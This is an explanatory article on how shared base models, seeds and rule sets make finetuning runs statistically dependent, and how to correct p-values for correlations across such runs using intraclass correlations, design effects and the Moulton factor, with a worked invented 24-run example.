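# Correct p-values for correlations across many finetuning runs

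## How studies of many finetuning runs are built, and what a p-value assumes

Researchers who study the internals of language models often support a claim with a correlation across many finetuning runs. They train dozens or hundreds of variants of a model, measure one quantity inside each variant and one in its behaviour, and report the correlation between the two, with a p-value as a check against chance. The usual formula for that p-value treats every run as independent evidence. But many of the runs start from the same model or learn from the same data, so they tend to resemble each other. Ecologists were already arguing about this statistical problem in the 1980s.

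### From base model to data point

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its developer first pretrains it on a very large body of text. A finetuning run then trains the model further on a smaller dataset and produces one finetuned model. The *base model* is the pretrained model from which a run starts. Its developer may have already trained it to follow instructions.

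A random number generator sets the initial weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the network) before pretraining and shuffles the training examples in both pretraining and finetuning. A *seed* is the number that starts the generator, so two runs with the same data and different finetuning seeds give slightly different models. Researchers repeat runs with new seeds to find out how much of a result is due to chance.

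A *rule set* is what the finetuning data teach, whether a rule, a collection of facts or a behaviour. For *Pando*, a benchmark for methods that examine models' internals, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) finetuned one small model 720 times to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car described by ten attributes. Each run learned its own randomly drawn decision tree, so the study has as many rule sets as runs. Other studies train several runs on one rule set and vary only the random seed.

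The researchers then take two numbers from each run, an internal measure and a behavioural measure. The internal measure comes from the activations, the values that the network computes between input and output. It may be the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. It may also be a score from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which words already rank highly there, or a distance between the activations of two models on the same input. The behavioural measure comes from the model's outputs, and may be, for example, the share of test questions it answers correctly or how often it breaks a rule.

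Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, measured how well a linear probe could read each of 70 factual relations from a pretrained model. They then finetuned the model on a version of each relation with arbitrary labels and tested it on examples left out of training. For the relation between places and continents, for example, they trained the model to match Paris with "crab" instead of Europe, then tested it on other places. Across the 70 relations, probe score and test accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven base models.

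In that design, the probe score is measured on the base model before finetuning. For one of the eleven models, Mehri and Schütze finetuned on each relation three times, with a new seed and a new assignment of labels each time. The three runs for a relation therefore have three test accuracies but share one probe score.

### Nested and crossed runs

Runs that share a base model or a rule set form a *cluster*. Clusters can be nested, where each lower-level item occurs in only one group, or crossed, where every level of one factor is combined with every level of another.

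| | Rule set A | Rule set B | Rule set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested: finetuning seeds used | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| Crossed: base models used | P, Q | P, Q | P, Q |

In the first row, seed 3 occurs only under rule set B, and each run is closely related only to other runs in its column. In the second row, the run that combines rule set B with base model P is related both to the other run on rule set B and to the other runs that start from P. Mehri and Schütze crossed relations with base models, which gives 770 finetuned models in the main analysis. Many studies mix the two arrangements. Zhong and colleagues, for example, crossed the depth of the decision tree, the kind of explanation the model learned to give, and the decision scenario, and nested 20 runs, each with its own tree, inside every combination.

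### Correlation, standard error and p-value

The Pearson correlation *r* measures how closely the points of a scatterplot follow a straight line. Write x for the internal measure, y for the behavioural one, and x̄ and ȳ for their means. Three sums suffice:

Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)², Syy = Σ(y − ȳ)², Sxy = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)

r = Sxy / √(Sxx · Syy)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The slope of the best-fitting line, b = Sxy / Sxx, describes the same relation in the units of the data, as the average change in y when x rises by one.

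Another set of runs would have given a slightly different slope. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation, the standard deviation of the estimate over imagined repetitions of the study. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption under test, here that the true correlation is zero. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives the test statistic t, which can also be computed from r alone. LibreTexts' *Hypothesis Test for a Correlation Using t Test* gives the standard form, in which n is the number of pairs of measurements:

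t = r · √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

The analyst compares t to a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information left after estimation, and fitting the line uses two, one for its height and one for its slope.

The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, under the null hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a probability that assumes *every* part of the statistical model is correct, including the null hypothesis. A small p-value therefore indicates that the data fit badly with these assumptions taken together, but it doesn't identify which one is wrong. For a correlation, the assumptions include a straight-line relation, roughly normal scatter around the line and, most importantly,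 independent observations. Violating independence can do more damage than violating normality or equal variances, because a positive correlation within groups makes the test reject true null hypotheses too often (Lazic, 2010, *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*).

Independence does not appear as a symbol in the formula for t, which may be why it is easy to forget. It enters through the standard error. Let eᵢ be the error of run i, the amount by which its y departs from the true line. If the x values are taken as fixed, the variance of the slope is

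Var(b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) · Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Sxx²

where the double sum runs over every pair of runs, including each run paired with itself. If the errors are independent, every covariance between two different runs is zero. Only the self-pairs survive, each contributing (xᵢ − x̄)² times the error variance σ², and the expression collapses to σ² / Sxx. The textbook standard error is the square root of that quantity, with σ² estimated from the scatter around the fitted line. Put it under the slope, simplify, and the formula for t above comes out.

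Suppose two runs share a rule set that is easier to learn than its x would predict. Both runs land above the line, so the covariance of their errors is positive. If both runs also have the same x, the product (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) is a square and cannot be negative. Every such pair adds to the true variance of the slope, but the textbook formula sets its contribution to zero, so the standard error is too small and t is too large.

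The number of pairs, n, also enters the calculation through the degrees of freedom, n − 2, which determine how large t must be for the p-value to fall below a threshold such as 0.05. In a worked example from the University of Saskatchewan with six pairs, and so four degrees of freedom, r must exceed 0.811 in absolute value. With 24 pairs, the same calculation requires an absolute value above about 0.404.

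### Pseudoreplication

Counting dependent observations as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. Hurlbert (1984) coined the term in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* and defined it as "the testing for treatment effects with an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis". The error term is the estimate of random variation that a test compares the effect with.

One of Hurlbert's examples concerns leaves rotting in a lake. An ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates at depths of one metre and ten metres, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets of bags shows that the two spots differ, but it doesn't support a claim about the two depths, since two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert considers the bags good data for comparing the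 two spots. Pseudoreplication arises only when the analyst uses the variation among bags at one spot to support a claim about depths in general.

He found the error in 27% of 176 published field experiments, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. He concluded that if errors are not independent, an analyst who sets the false-positive rate at 5% does not know the real rate.

Lazic describes the error more briefly as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. He illustrates it with invented data from two rats, each measured ten times, and tests whether the rats come from a population with a mean of 50. Analyzing all 20 measurements gives t = −7.75 on 19 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Analyzing the two rat averages gives t = −2.07 on one degree of freedom and a p-value of 0.287. The p-values differ because counting all 20 measurements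 as independent both shrinks the standard error and adds degrees of freedom. Measuring the same two rats more times would provide much more information about those rats but almost none about the population.

The same problem affects correlations. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a study in which researchers measure ten patients before and after a treatment and correlate their main measure with a clinical condition. With one point per patient, there are 8 degrees of freedom, and a correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Pooling the before and after measurements into 20 points lowers the threshold to 0.44, even though there are still only ten patients.

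Training several seeds on one rule set can be like measuring one patient several times. Statistics Done Wrong's *Pseudoreplication* gives the example of a trial that takes a patient's blood pressure on ten days, so that a genetic tendency to low pressure is counted ten times. Similarly, a rule set's ease of learning is counted once for every seed trained on it.

### An invented dataset of 24 runs

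Methods can be compared on the same small dataset, which is invented so that a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. All the runs start from one base model. There are six rule sets, A to F, with four finetuning runs nested in each, for a total of 24 runs. Each run has its own seed.

The internal measure x is a probe score taken on the base model before finetuning, as in Mehri and Schütze's design, so it is the same for all four runs on a rule set. The behavioural score y comes from each finetuned model and varies with the seed. Both variables are centred by subtracting the mean of all 24 runs, which is why half the x values are negative.

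| Rule set | x | y of the four runs | Mean of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −1, −1, −3, −3 | −2 |
| B | −3 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −3, −3, −5, −5 | −4 |
| D | 1 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 0, 0, −2, −2 | −1 |
| F | 5 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3 |

Standard software would analyse the 24 rows as follows. The sums are Sxx = 280, Syy = 184 and Sxy = 104, so the correlation is 104 / √(280 × 184) = 0.458 and the slope is 104 / 280 = 0.371. The squared residuals sum to 145.4. Dividing by 22 degrees of freedom gives an error variance of 6.61, so the standard error of the slope is √(6.61 / 280) = 0.154. Then t = 0.371 / 0.154 = 2.42, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.024. This is the *naive p-value*, calculated by treating every run as an independent observation. At the usual 5% threshold, the paper would report a significant positive correlation between probe score and behaviour.

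The departures from the line look less reassuring. All the runs on B, D and F lie above it, and all the runs on C and E lie below. Only the runs on A fall on both sides. The extra seeds also added no new values of x, since the spreadsheet contains only six probe scores, each appearing four times. A correlation of 0.458 exceeds the significance threshold for 24 pairs, which is 0.404, but not the threshold for six pairs, which is 0.811. Whether the correlation is significant therefore depends on whether the dataset contains 24 observations of the relation between x and y or only six.

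## How alike runs are when they share a base model, a seed or a rule set

Where the invented dataset falls between six observations and 24 depends on how closely the runs on one rule set resemble each other. Statisticians express this resemblance as the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variance in a score that lies between clusters:

ICC = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

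The ICC is also the expected correlation between the scores of two runs from the same cluster. If it is 1, all runs in a cluster have the same score, so a second run adds no information. Two runs from the same cluster are no more alike than two from different clusters if the ICC is 0. The ICC depends on the score as well as the cluster, so the same runs can have a high ICC for an internal measure and a low one for behaviour.

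### A shared base model

Finetuning changes a base model's weights but leaves much of them recognisable. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared the weights of 21 models with the same architecture, twelve of them finetuned from Llama 2. Their tests identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models, starting from its base model, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They call two models independent if their initial weights came from separate random draws, even if both models then trained on the same data. That definition works for tracing where a model came from, but it is too loose for a correlation test, because shared data can also make models behave alike.

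Recognisable weights do not imply similar behaviour. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this by pretraining a small base model 278 times, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The model was a six-layer transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It learned about an artificial map of 5,175 cities from strings that state facts such as the distance between two cities, but it never received the cities' coordinates.

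They then finetuned every model on the new task of finding the angle between two line segments, each joining two cities. In the training examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two regions, and the generalization score is the share of answers within ten degrees of the correct angle.

The final pretraining losses, which measure prediction error, fell within a 5% band, but generalization scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30, while 216 scored no higher than 0.205, about the most a model achieves without a joint map of the two regions. Models with lower loss tended to generalize better (r = −0.41), but the 10% with the lowest loss included only two of the best 15. Yang and Park also finetuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each first reached a common loss. Their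 scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the finished base models.

To compare this spread with the effect of the finetuning seed, they finetuned each of seven base models with fourteen seeds, which changed only the order of the finetuning data.

| Base model's original score | Lowest of 14 runs | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
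| 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| 0.205 or less | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| 0.205 or less | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

The two strongest base models never fell below 0.31 and the two weakest never rose above 0.10. The finetuning seed made much difference only for the borderline models. The ICC in this grid is 0.899, but Yang and Park had picked the seven models to cover the whole range, which exaggerates the variance between base models. When they repeated this with 43 randomly chosen base models and ten finetuning seeds each, the ICC was 0.736. The standard deviation was 0.036 between base models and 0.021 within them, so about three quarters of the variance lies between base models. The lower ICC is the better guide for planning another study, though it still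 comes from one small artificial world.

Yang and Park also tested how a base model makes its runs alike. They trained two poor base models to reproduce the fifth-layer activations of a good one, and continued this training during finetuning. Generalization rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the same two models to reproduce the good model's outputs instead left both at 0.07. Runs from one base model thus inherit an internal organization that limits what finetuning can achieve. The base model can therefore affect both measures when a study correlates an internal measure with a behavioral one.

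There is less evidence from real language models. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small open models, each have ten public pretraining runs. Yang and Park finetuned all of them on a task that requires combining two learned facts. Accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger. They used only one finetuning seed per base model in that comparison, so the ranges include some finetuning noise. They leave open whether the effect persists in much larger models.

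For a model with seven billion parameters (weights), Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, provide another kind of comparison. They made 20 variants of Qwen2.5-7B by training adapters, small sets of additional weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. The variants differed in training data, adapter size, number of training steps and seed. Each answered 15,361 questions from a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test. Yang and Chen marked every answer right or wrong and correlated the marks for each pair of variants. The 190 correlations ran from 0.847 to 0.939, with a median of 0.896. (The pairs overlap, since each variant belongs to 19 of them.)

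These figures are not ICCs and should not be used in a formula that requires one. A correlation across questions is high partly because some questions are hard for almost any model, so it needs a baseline from unrelated models. Yang and Chen provide such a baseline for a different quantity, the average of the two test scores. They estimated how strongly two models' averages would correlate across new sets of questions. The median correlation was 0.56 for pairs of variants, while the mean correlations between the variants and two models from other developers were 0.37 and 0.21. Variants that share a base model are still more alike than unrelated models, but by much less than a correlation of 0.896 would suggest.

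*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 150 models refused each of a fixed set of requests. The average correlation was 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, 0.811 between those that shared only pretraining data and 0.779 between those that shared neither.

When every run starts from the same base model, as in the invented dataset, researchers cannot tell from the data how the result would change with another base model.

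### What "the same seed" can mean

If two finetuned models both descend from "pretraining seed 3" because they start from the same pretrained weights, they share a base model, and everything above applies. The seed number is then only a label for the pretraining run that produced those weights.

Experiments that separate this inheritance from finetuning noise use a design that MultiBERTs popularized in 2022. MultiBERTs is a collection of BERT models, an earlier kind of language model, pretrained with different seeds so that researchers can finetune each one with several seeds. In 2025, PolyPythias extended the idea to models that generate text, repeating pretraining at several sizes, including Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Results from such collections are mixed. As Chang and colleagues recount, changing the pretraining seed in the BERT collections affected task predictions less than changing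 the finetuning seed did, but it did shift measures of social bias.

In their own 150 models, pretraining data accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance in the overall refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the later training for 19%. All three estimates have wide intervals. Among models with the same pretraining data, the pretraining run would then account for 32 / (32 + 19), or about 63%, of the variance. This is lower than Yang and Park's 0.736, which was for a very different behaviour.

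A rerun repeats the training with the same seed, data and code, so it starts from the same initial weights and sees the data in the same order. Graphics processors can still add numbers in a slightly different order, and the resulting rounding differences grow over a long training run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their billion-parameter models twice more from its original seed. After identical further training, the refusal profiles of the original and the reruns correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds but the same data, and 0.985 for models that shared a single pretraining run. Repeating the seed therefore recovered little of the similarity that comes from sharing the trained weights.

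A finetuning run is much shorter, so its rerun may stay closer to the original. If the hardware and software are fully deterministic, the rerun is an exact copy, and entering it as a new row in the spreadsheet adds no information.

Reusing seed numbers across conditions is the easiest case to overlook. For example, researchers might finetune on rule sets A, B and C with seeds 1 to 4 for each. If the datasets have the same length, seed 1 can shuffle all three the same way, so that the seventh example comes first in each. If the runs train adapters of the same shape, seed 1 can also give them identical starting adapter weights. Runs that share a seed number then form clusters that cut across the rule sets. Whether this matters depends on how much the data order or the starting adapter weights affect the final score.

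Sharing a seed may make runs more alike, even across different finetuning conditions. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports finetuning GPT-2, a small older model, under several conditions with the same five seeds, and measures the shift in the model's grammatical preferences. In one condition the shifts were 0.76, 0.68, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.66. In a condition designed to push the other way they were −0.47, −0.39, −0.49, −0.42 and −0.38. The seeds rank identically by the size of the shift in these two conditions, and the sizes correlate at 0.97. In a third condition only the two smallest shifts swap places, but the control condition has a different order. These results are a reason to check for seed effects, but five seeds and one small model are too little data to estimate how strong those effects are.

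For pretraining, Yang and Park separated the effects of the two things a seed sets, the initial weights and the data order. They combined the initial weights of each of ten seeds with the data order of every other, which required 90 new pretraining runs. Initial weights from high-scoring seeds did not tend to do better with other data orders. A seed's original score correlated at −0.12 with the average for the same initial weights under other orders, and at 0.02 with the average for the same order under other initial weights. The two best new combinations scored 0.36 and 0.35, each higher than both of the seeds it came from. Each combination was pretrained only once, so individual scores are noisy, but a strong effect of either the initial weights or the data order should have appeared in the averages.

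Chang and colleagues found the same result for refusal profiles. Pairs sharing only the initial weights correlated at 0.822, as did pairs sharing only the data order, while pairs sharing neither correlated at 0.823. Extending this to finetuning would be risky, because two finetuning runs with the same data order often also start from the same base model, so they can diverge less than two models trained from scratch.

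An ingredient can affect scores even when sharing it does little to make runs alike. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) pretrained ten one-billion-parameter models that differed only in initial weights and ten that differed only in data order, and scores varied in both groups. The amount of variation was closely related to how much a single run's score fluctuated over its last checkpoints, the copies saved during training (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Researchers who cannot afford repeated pretraining can use that fluctuation as a rough sign of which scores are sensitive to the seed.

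### A shared rule set

Runs on one rule set resemble each other for more ordinary reasons. One is how easy the rule is for a given base model to learn. A new finetuning seed changes the order in which the model reads the examples, but not how well the rule fits what the model already represents. (Difficulty may also affect the internal measure, in which case it can produce a correlation by itself.)

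The amount of data has the same effect. If rule set A comes with 500 examples and rule set B with 5,000, every run on A gets less training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) finetuned models on synthetic documents about invented circumstances, and gave each set of circumstances the same token budget because changing the total amount of training text changed the measured behaviour. Equal budgets remove one difference between the clusters but leave differences in difficulty and wording.

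Runs on the same rule set share wording because they usually learn from the same documents, often written by one language model from one set of instructions. A phrase that happens to make the rule obvious, or to suggest a wrong one, then affects every run. In the same study, the researchers repeated one setting five times with a new sample of documents for each run, but drew all five samples from one pool of generated text. Agreement among such runs shows that the choice of documents from the pool matters little, but it can't show how much the results would have changed with a differently worded pool.

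Some designs partly remove this link. Mehri and Schütze used new labels for each repeat, so the chance features of one labelling don't affect every run on a relation. Zhong and colleagues went further by using separate decision trees, but the 20 runs in each combination of settings were still partly alike in difficulty and wording.

How far runs on the same data differ by seed alone varies greatly with the score:

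- Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, finetuned two base models on two datasets, with five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the finetuned model fulfilled was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.
- In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), an internal measure of social bias had a standard deviation of just 0.003 across three finetuning seeds, on each of two datasets.
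- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports both extremes in one 35-billion-parameter model. Accuracy varied more between three seeds than with any change of data or training recipe, and the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Yet the model reasoned in Greek, as intended, in all of its responses under all three seeds.

The ICC for the dataset is low when changing the seed moves a score more than changing the data does, and extra seeds then add information. The ICC may be close to 1 if the seed hardly affects the score. For a probe score taken before finetuning, it is exactly 1 across rule sets on one base model, because they all share the same score.

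The spread between seeds gives only the variance within clusters. An ICC for rule sets also requires many rule sets, with several runs on each. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) has runs of this kind for tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B finetuned three times on each of 30 tasks at each of seven data sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples. Splitting the variance of those 630 accuracies into variance between and within tasks would give an ICC for tasks at each data size, although the seed in that study also determines which examples the model receives.

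Yang and Chen found that two variants finetuned on the same data mixture correlated only 0.010 more highly than variants finetuned on different mixtures. But their four mixtures were arbitrary portions of one general instruction dataset. Datasets that teach different rules should differ far more, so this figure is weak evidence about the ICC of a rule set, and the table has no estimate of that ICC.

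| Shared ingredient | Route to similarity | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run (base model) | Same trained weights and internal organisation | ICC 0.736 for generalization across 43 random base models (Yang and Park); refusal profiles 0.984, against 0.811 with only shared data (Chang and colleagues) |
| Pretraining data only | Same text to learn from | Refusal profiles 0.811, against 0.779 with different data (Chang and colleagues) |
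| Pretraining seed, in a rerun | Same initial weights and data order, different rounding | Refusal profiles 0.844, against 0.814 with different seeds (Chang and colleagues) |
| Only initial weights, or only data order, in pretraining | One half of the seed's random choices | No detectable similarity (Yang and Park; Chang and colleagues) |
| Finetuning seed number: data order | Examples in the same positions | No ICC found; similar ranking of five seeds in three of four conditions (*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*) |
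| Finetuning seed number: adapter initialization | Same random starting weights in the adapter | None found |
| Rule set: difficulty | Same fit to what the base model represents | None found |
| Rule set: data size | Same amount of practice | No ICC found; the amount of text does change behaviour (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*) |
| Rule set: wording | Same helpful or misleading phrases | None found |

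## How dependence inflates the sample size and shrinks the p-value

An analyst can use the ICC to calculate how many independent runs a set of related runs is equivalent to. The calculation is simplest for an average score. For a slope or a correlation, the analyst also needs to know how strongly the internal measure is clustered.

### From the ICC to an effective sample size

Suppose a study has m runs on one rule set. Each score has variance σ², and any two scores have correlation ρ, the ICC. The variance of their sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. There are m variances of σ², plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different runs. Turning the sum into a mean divides its variance by m²:

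Var(ȳ) = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ² / m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent runs would give σ² / m. The last bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. With k rule sets of m runs each, the same factor applies to the average over all km runs, provided that runs on different rule sets are independent. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision:

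n_eff = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Yang and Park's 43 randomly chosen base models have ten finetuning seeds each. The ICC of 0.736 gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.736 = 7.6, so the 430 runs estimate average generalization about as precisely as 56 independent runs would.

Running more seeds per base model would barely increase the effective sample size. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by m gives k / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks toward zero, so the effective sample size approaches k/ρ but never exceeds it. For the 43 base models, that limit is 58. Going from ten seeds per base model to a hundred would take 3,870 more runs and add the equivalent of two independent runs, while ten runs from a single new base model would add the equivalent of 1.3.

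Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight language models, ten times per item, whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On the part of the benchmark where half the answers were correct, the ICC for judgments of the same item lay between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten judgments were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and more repeats could not have raised that above a ceiling of two.

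### Slopes and correlations

A test of a correlation depends on the variance of the slope, the earlier double sum over pairs of runs. The runs paired with themselves give the textbook variance, σ² / Sxx, and pairs from different clusters contribute nothing. For two different runs in one cluster, the covariance of the errors is ρe·σ², where ρe is the ICC of the errors, and the sum multiplies it by the product of the two x deviations. Let ρx be the average of those products over all same-cluster pairs, divided by the average squared deviation, Sxx / n. This is the ICC of x, read as a correlation between pairs. There are n(m − 1) such ordered pairs, so their products sum to (m − 1)·ρx·Sxx, and the variance becomes

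Var(b) = (σ² / Sxx) · [1 + (m − 1)·ρx·ρe]

Economists call this bracket the Moulton factor, after a 1986 paper by Brent Moulton. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for empirical researchers, describes it as the ratio of a regression coefficient's true variance to its textbook variance, assuming that the predictor and the errors are each equally correlated within clusters.

Because the formula multiplies the two correlations, inflation requires clustering in both x and the errors. If runs on one rule set have similar errors but unrelated values of x, then ρx is 0 and the textbook standard error is right. The worst case is when x is the same for every run in a cluster, so that ρx is 1 and the factor equals the ordinary design effect. x is constant within a cluster when it is a probe score taken before finetuning or any other property of the rule set, such as the number of training examples.

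For y, the relevant ICC is that of the residuals from the fitted line. Suppose the finetuned models behave very differently from one rule set to another, but x predicts those differences perfectly. The raw scores then have a high ICC, but the test needs no correction because the ICC of the residuals is zero.

At the other extreme, x varies only within clusters and has the same average in each, as when four runs on every rule set use the same four learning rates. The deviations of x then sum to zero within each cluster, so the products of deviations from different runs exactly cancel the squared deviations. As a result, ρx is −1/(m − 1) and the factor shrinks to 1 − ρe. The textbook standard error is now too large because it counts the difficulty of the rule set as noise, even though that difficulty cancels when runs on the same rule set are compared. The test is therefore too conservative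 and will miss real effects.

Hounyo (2026), in *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?*, simulated 40 clusters of ten observations. The true variance was 7.94 times the naive variance when the predictor was constant within clusters, and 0.229 times the naive variance when it varied only within them. Both ratios fit the formula with a ρe of about 0.77.

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines when language models recommend a particular person. Żatuchin sent 120 prompts, such as a request for the best estate agent in a city, to four models with web search, five times each. Of the 2,400 answers, 25.8% named an individual. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the 20 answers to each prompt was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407.

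Each prompt is in a single language, so a comparison between languages needs the full correction for clustering. On nine English prompts and their exact translations, the models named someone in 66 of 180 answers in English and 28 of 180 in the local language. A test that treats the 360 answers as independent gives p = 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. Correcting for clustering raises p to 0.074.

The same correction would go in the wrong direction for a comparison between models. Every model answered every prompt, so the prompts act as *blocks*, groups within which the models are compared. If a prompt tends to elicit names, it does so for all four models, and the tendency cancels out. Żatuchin therefore shuffled the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times and found p < 0.0001 for the differences between models, whose naming rates ran from 9.3% to 38.0%. If all 20 answers to a prompt were equally correlated,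 the Moulton factor here would be 1 − 0.258 = 0.74. The real factor is probably higher, because five answers from one model to the same prompt are likely to resemble each other more than answers from different models do.

### The 24 runs

In the invented dataset, all four runs on a rule set share one probe score, so ρx is 1. The residual ICC comes from splitting the squared residuals into a part between rule sets and a part within them.

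The average residual for each rule set is its mean y minus the height of the fitted line: −0.14 for A, 2.11 for B, −3.63 for C, 2.63 for D, −2.11 for E and 1.14 for F. The squares of these averages sum to 30.3. Each average covers four runs, so together they account for 121.4 of the total of 145.4. Fitting the line uses two of the six degrees of freedom, which leaves four, so the between-cluster mean square is 121.4 / 4 = 30.3. The remaining 24.0 comes from individual runs, each one unit above or below the average of its rule set. Each rule set has three degrees of freedom, 18 in all, so the within-cluster mean square is 24.0 / 18 = 1.33.

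On average, the between-cluster mean square equals the within-cluster variance plus four times the between-cluster variance. The estimate of the between-cluster variance is therefore (30.3 − 1.33) / 4 = 7.25, and

ρe = 7.25 / (7.25 + 1.33) = 0.845

design effect = 1 + 3 × 0.845 = 3.53

n_eff = 24 / 3.53 = 6.8

The 24 runs carry about as much information as seven independent ones. Adding more seeds per rule set would barely help, because at the estimated ICC of 0.845 the effective sample size cannot exceed 6 / 0.845 = 7.1. An ICC estimated from only six rule sets is very uncertain, and with normally distributed errors its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.98. Across that interval, though, the effective sample size of the 24 runs only falls from 8.9 to 6.1.

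Multiplying the naive standard error of 0.154 by √3.53 gives 0.289, which is still too small because the naive analysis also underestimates the error variance. The scatter around the line gives an estimate of 6.61, but the two variance components add up to about 8.6. The estimate is low because the line was fitted to only six shared errors, which it could follow more closely than 24 separate ones. With both corrections, the standard error is √(8.6 × 3.53 / 280) = 0.329, and t falls from 2.42 to 1.13. Replacing n with 6.8 in the textbook formula for t gives the same value. The p-value rises from 0.024 to about 0.3.

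The result would have been different if x had varied within rule sets. The example in the table below still has clusters of four and a residual ICC of 0.845, and the error variance is assumed to be known.

| How x varies | ρx | Moulton factor | True standard error divided by the textbook one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all runs on a rule set | 1 | 3.53 | 1.88 |
| Partly shared | 0.5 | 2.27 | 1.51 |
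| Unrelated to the rule set | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only within rule sets | −0.33 | 0.155 | 0.39 |

### How often the naive test goes wrong

If there is no real effect, the naive t should exceed 1.96 in absolute value about 5% of the time in a large study. Clustering stretches the distribution of t by the square root of the Moulton factor, so the actual false-positive rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 / √(factor) in absolute value. For a predictor fixed within clusters, that gives these approximate rates:

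| Runs per cluster | ICC 0.10 | ICC 0.50 | ICC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 22% | 30% |
| 13 | 19% | 46% | 56% |
| 100 | 55% | 78% | 83% |

The table omits the number of clusters (here, rule sets) because it has little effect on the false positive rate unless there are very few. Doubling the number of clusters makes the estimate more precise, but the naive standard error shrinks in proportion, so it is still too small by the same factor. With very few clusters, the false positive rate is higher than the table shows because the naive test also underestimates the error variance. For six clusters of four runs and an ICC of 0.845, the naive test would give a false positive a little more than a third of the time.

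Aarts, Verhage and colleagues (2014) obtained similar rates by simulation in *A solution to dependency*. They simulated two groups with no true difference between them, each with 25 clusters and an ICC of 0.10 or 0.50, and compared them using a t-test that ignored the clusters. This test is equivalent to a regression on a predictor coded 0 or 1 that is the same for every observation in a cluster. The false-positive rate rose steadily with the number of observations per cluster. It was nearly 20% at an ICC of 0.10 with 13 observations per cluster, and reached 80% in the worst case. A multilevel analysis, which models the clusters explicitly, kept the rate at the nominal level.

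These settings were plausible for neuroscience. Among the articles that reported cluster sizes, the median was 13 observations per cluster, and the residual ICC averaged 0.19 in 36 analyses of real data. Finetuning studies usually have fewer runs per cluster, but the ICC can be much higher, as it was for Yang and Park's base models.

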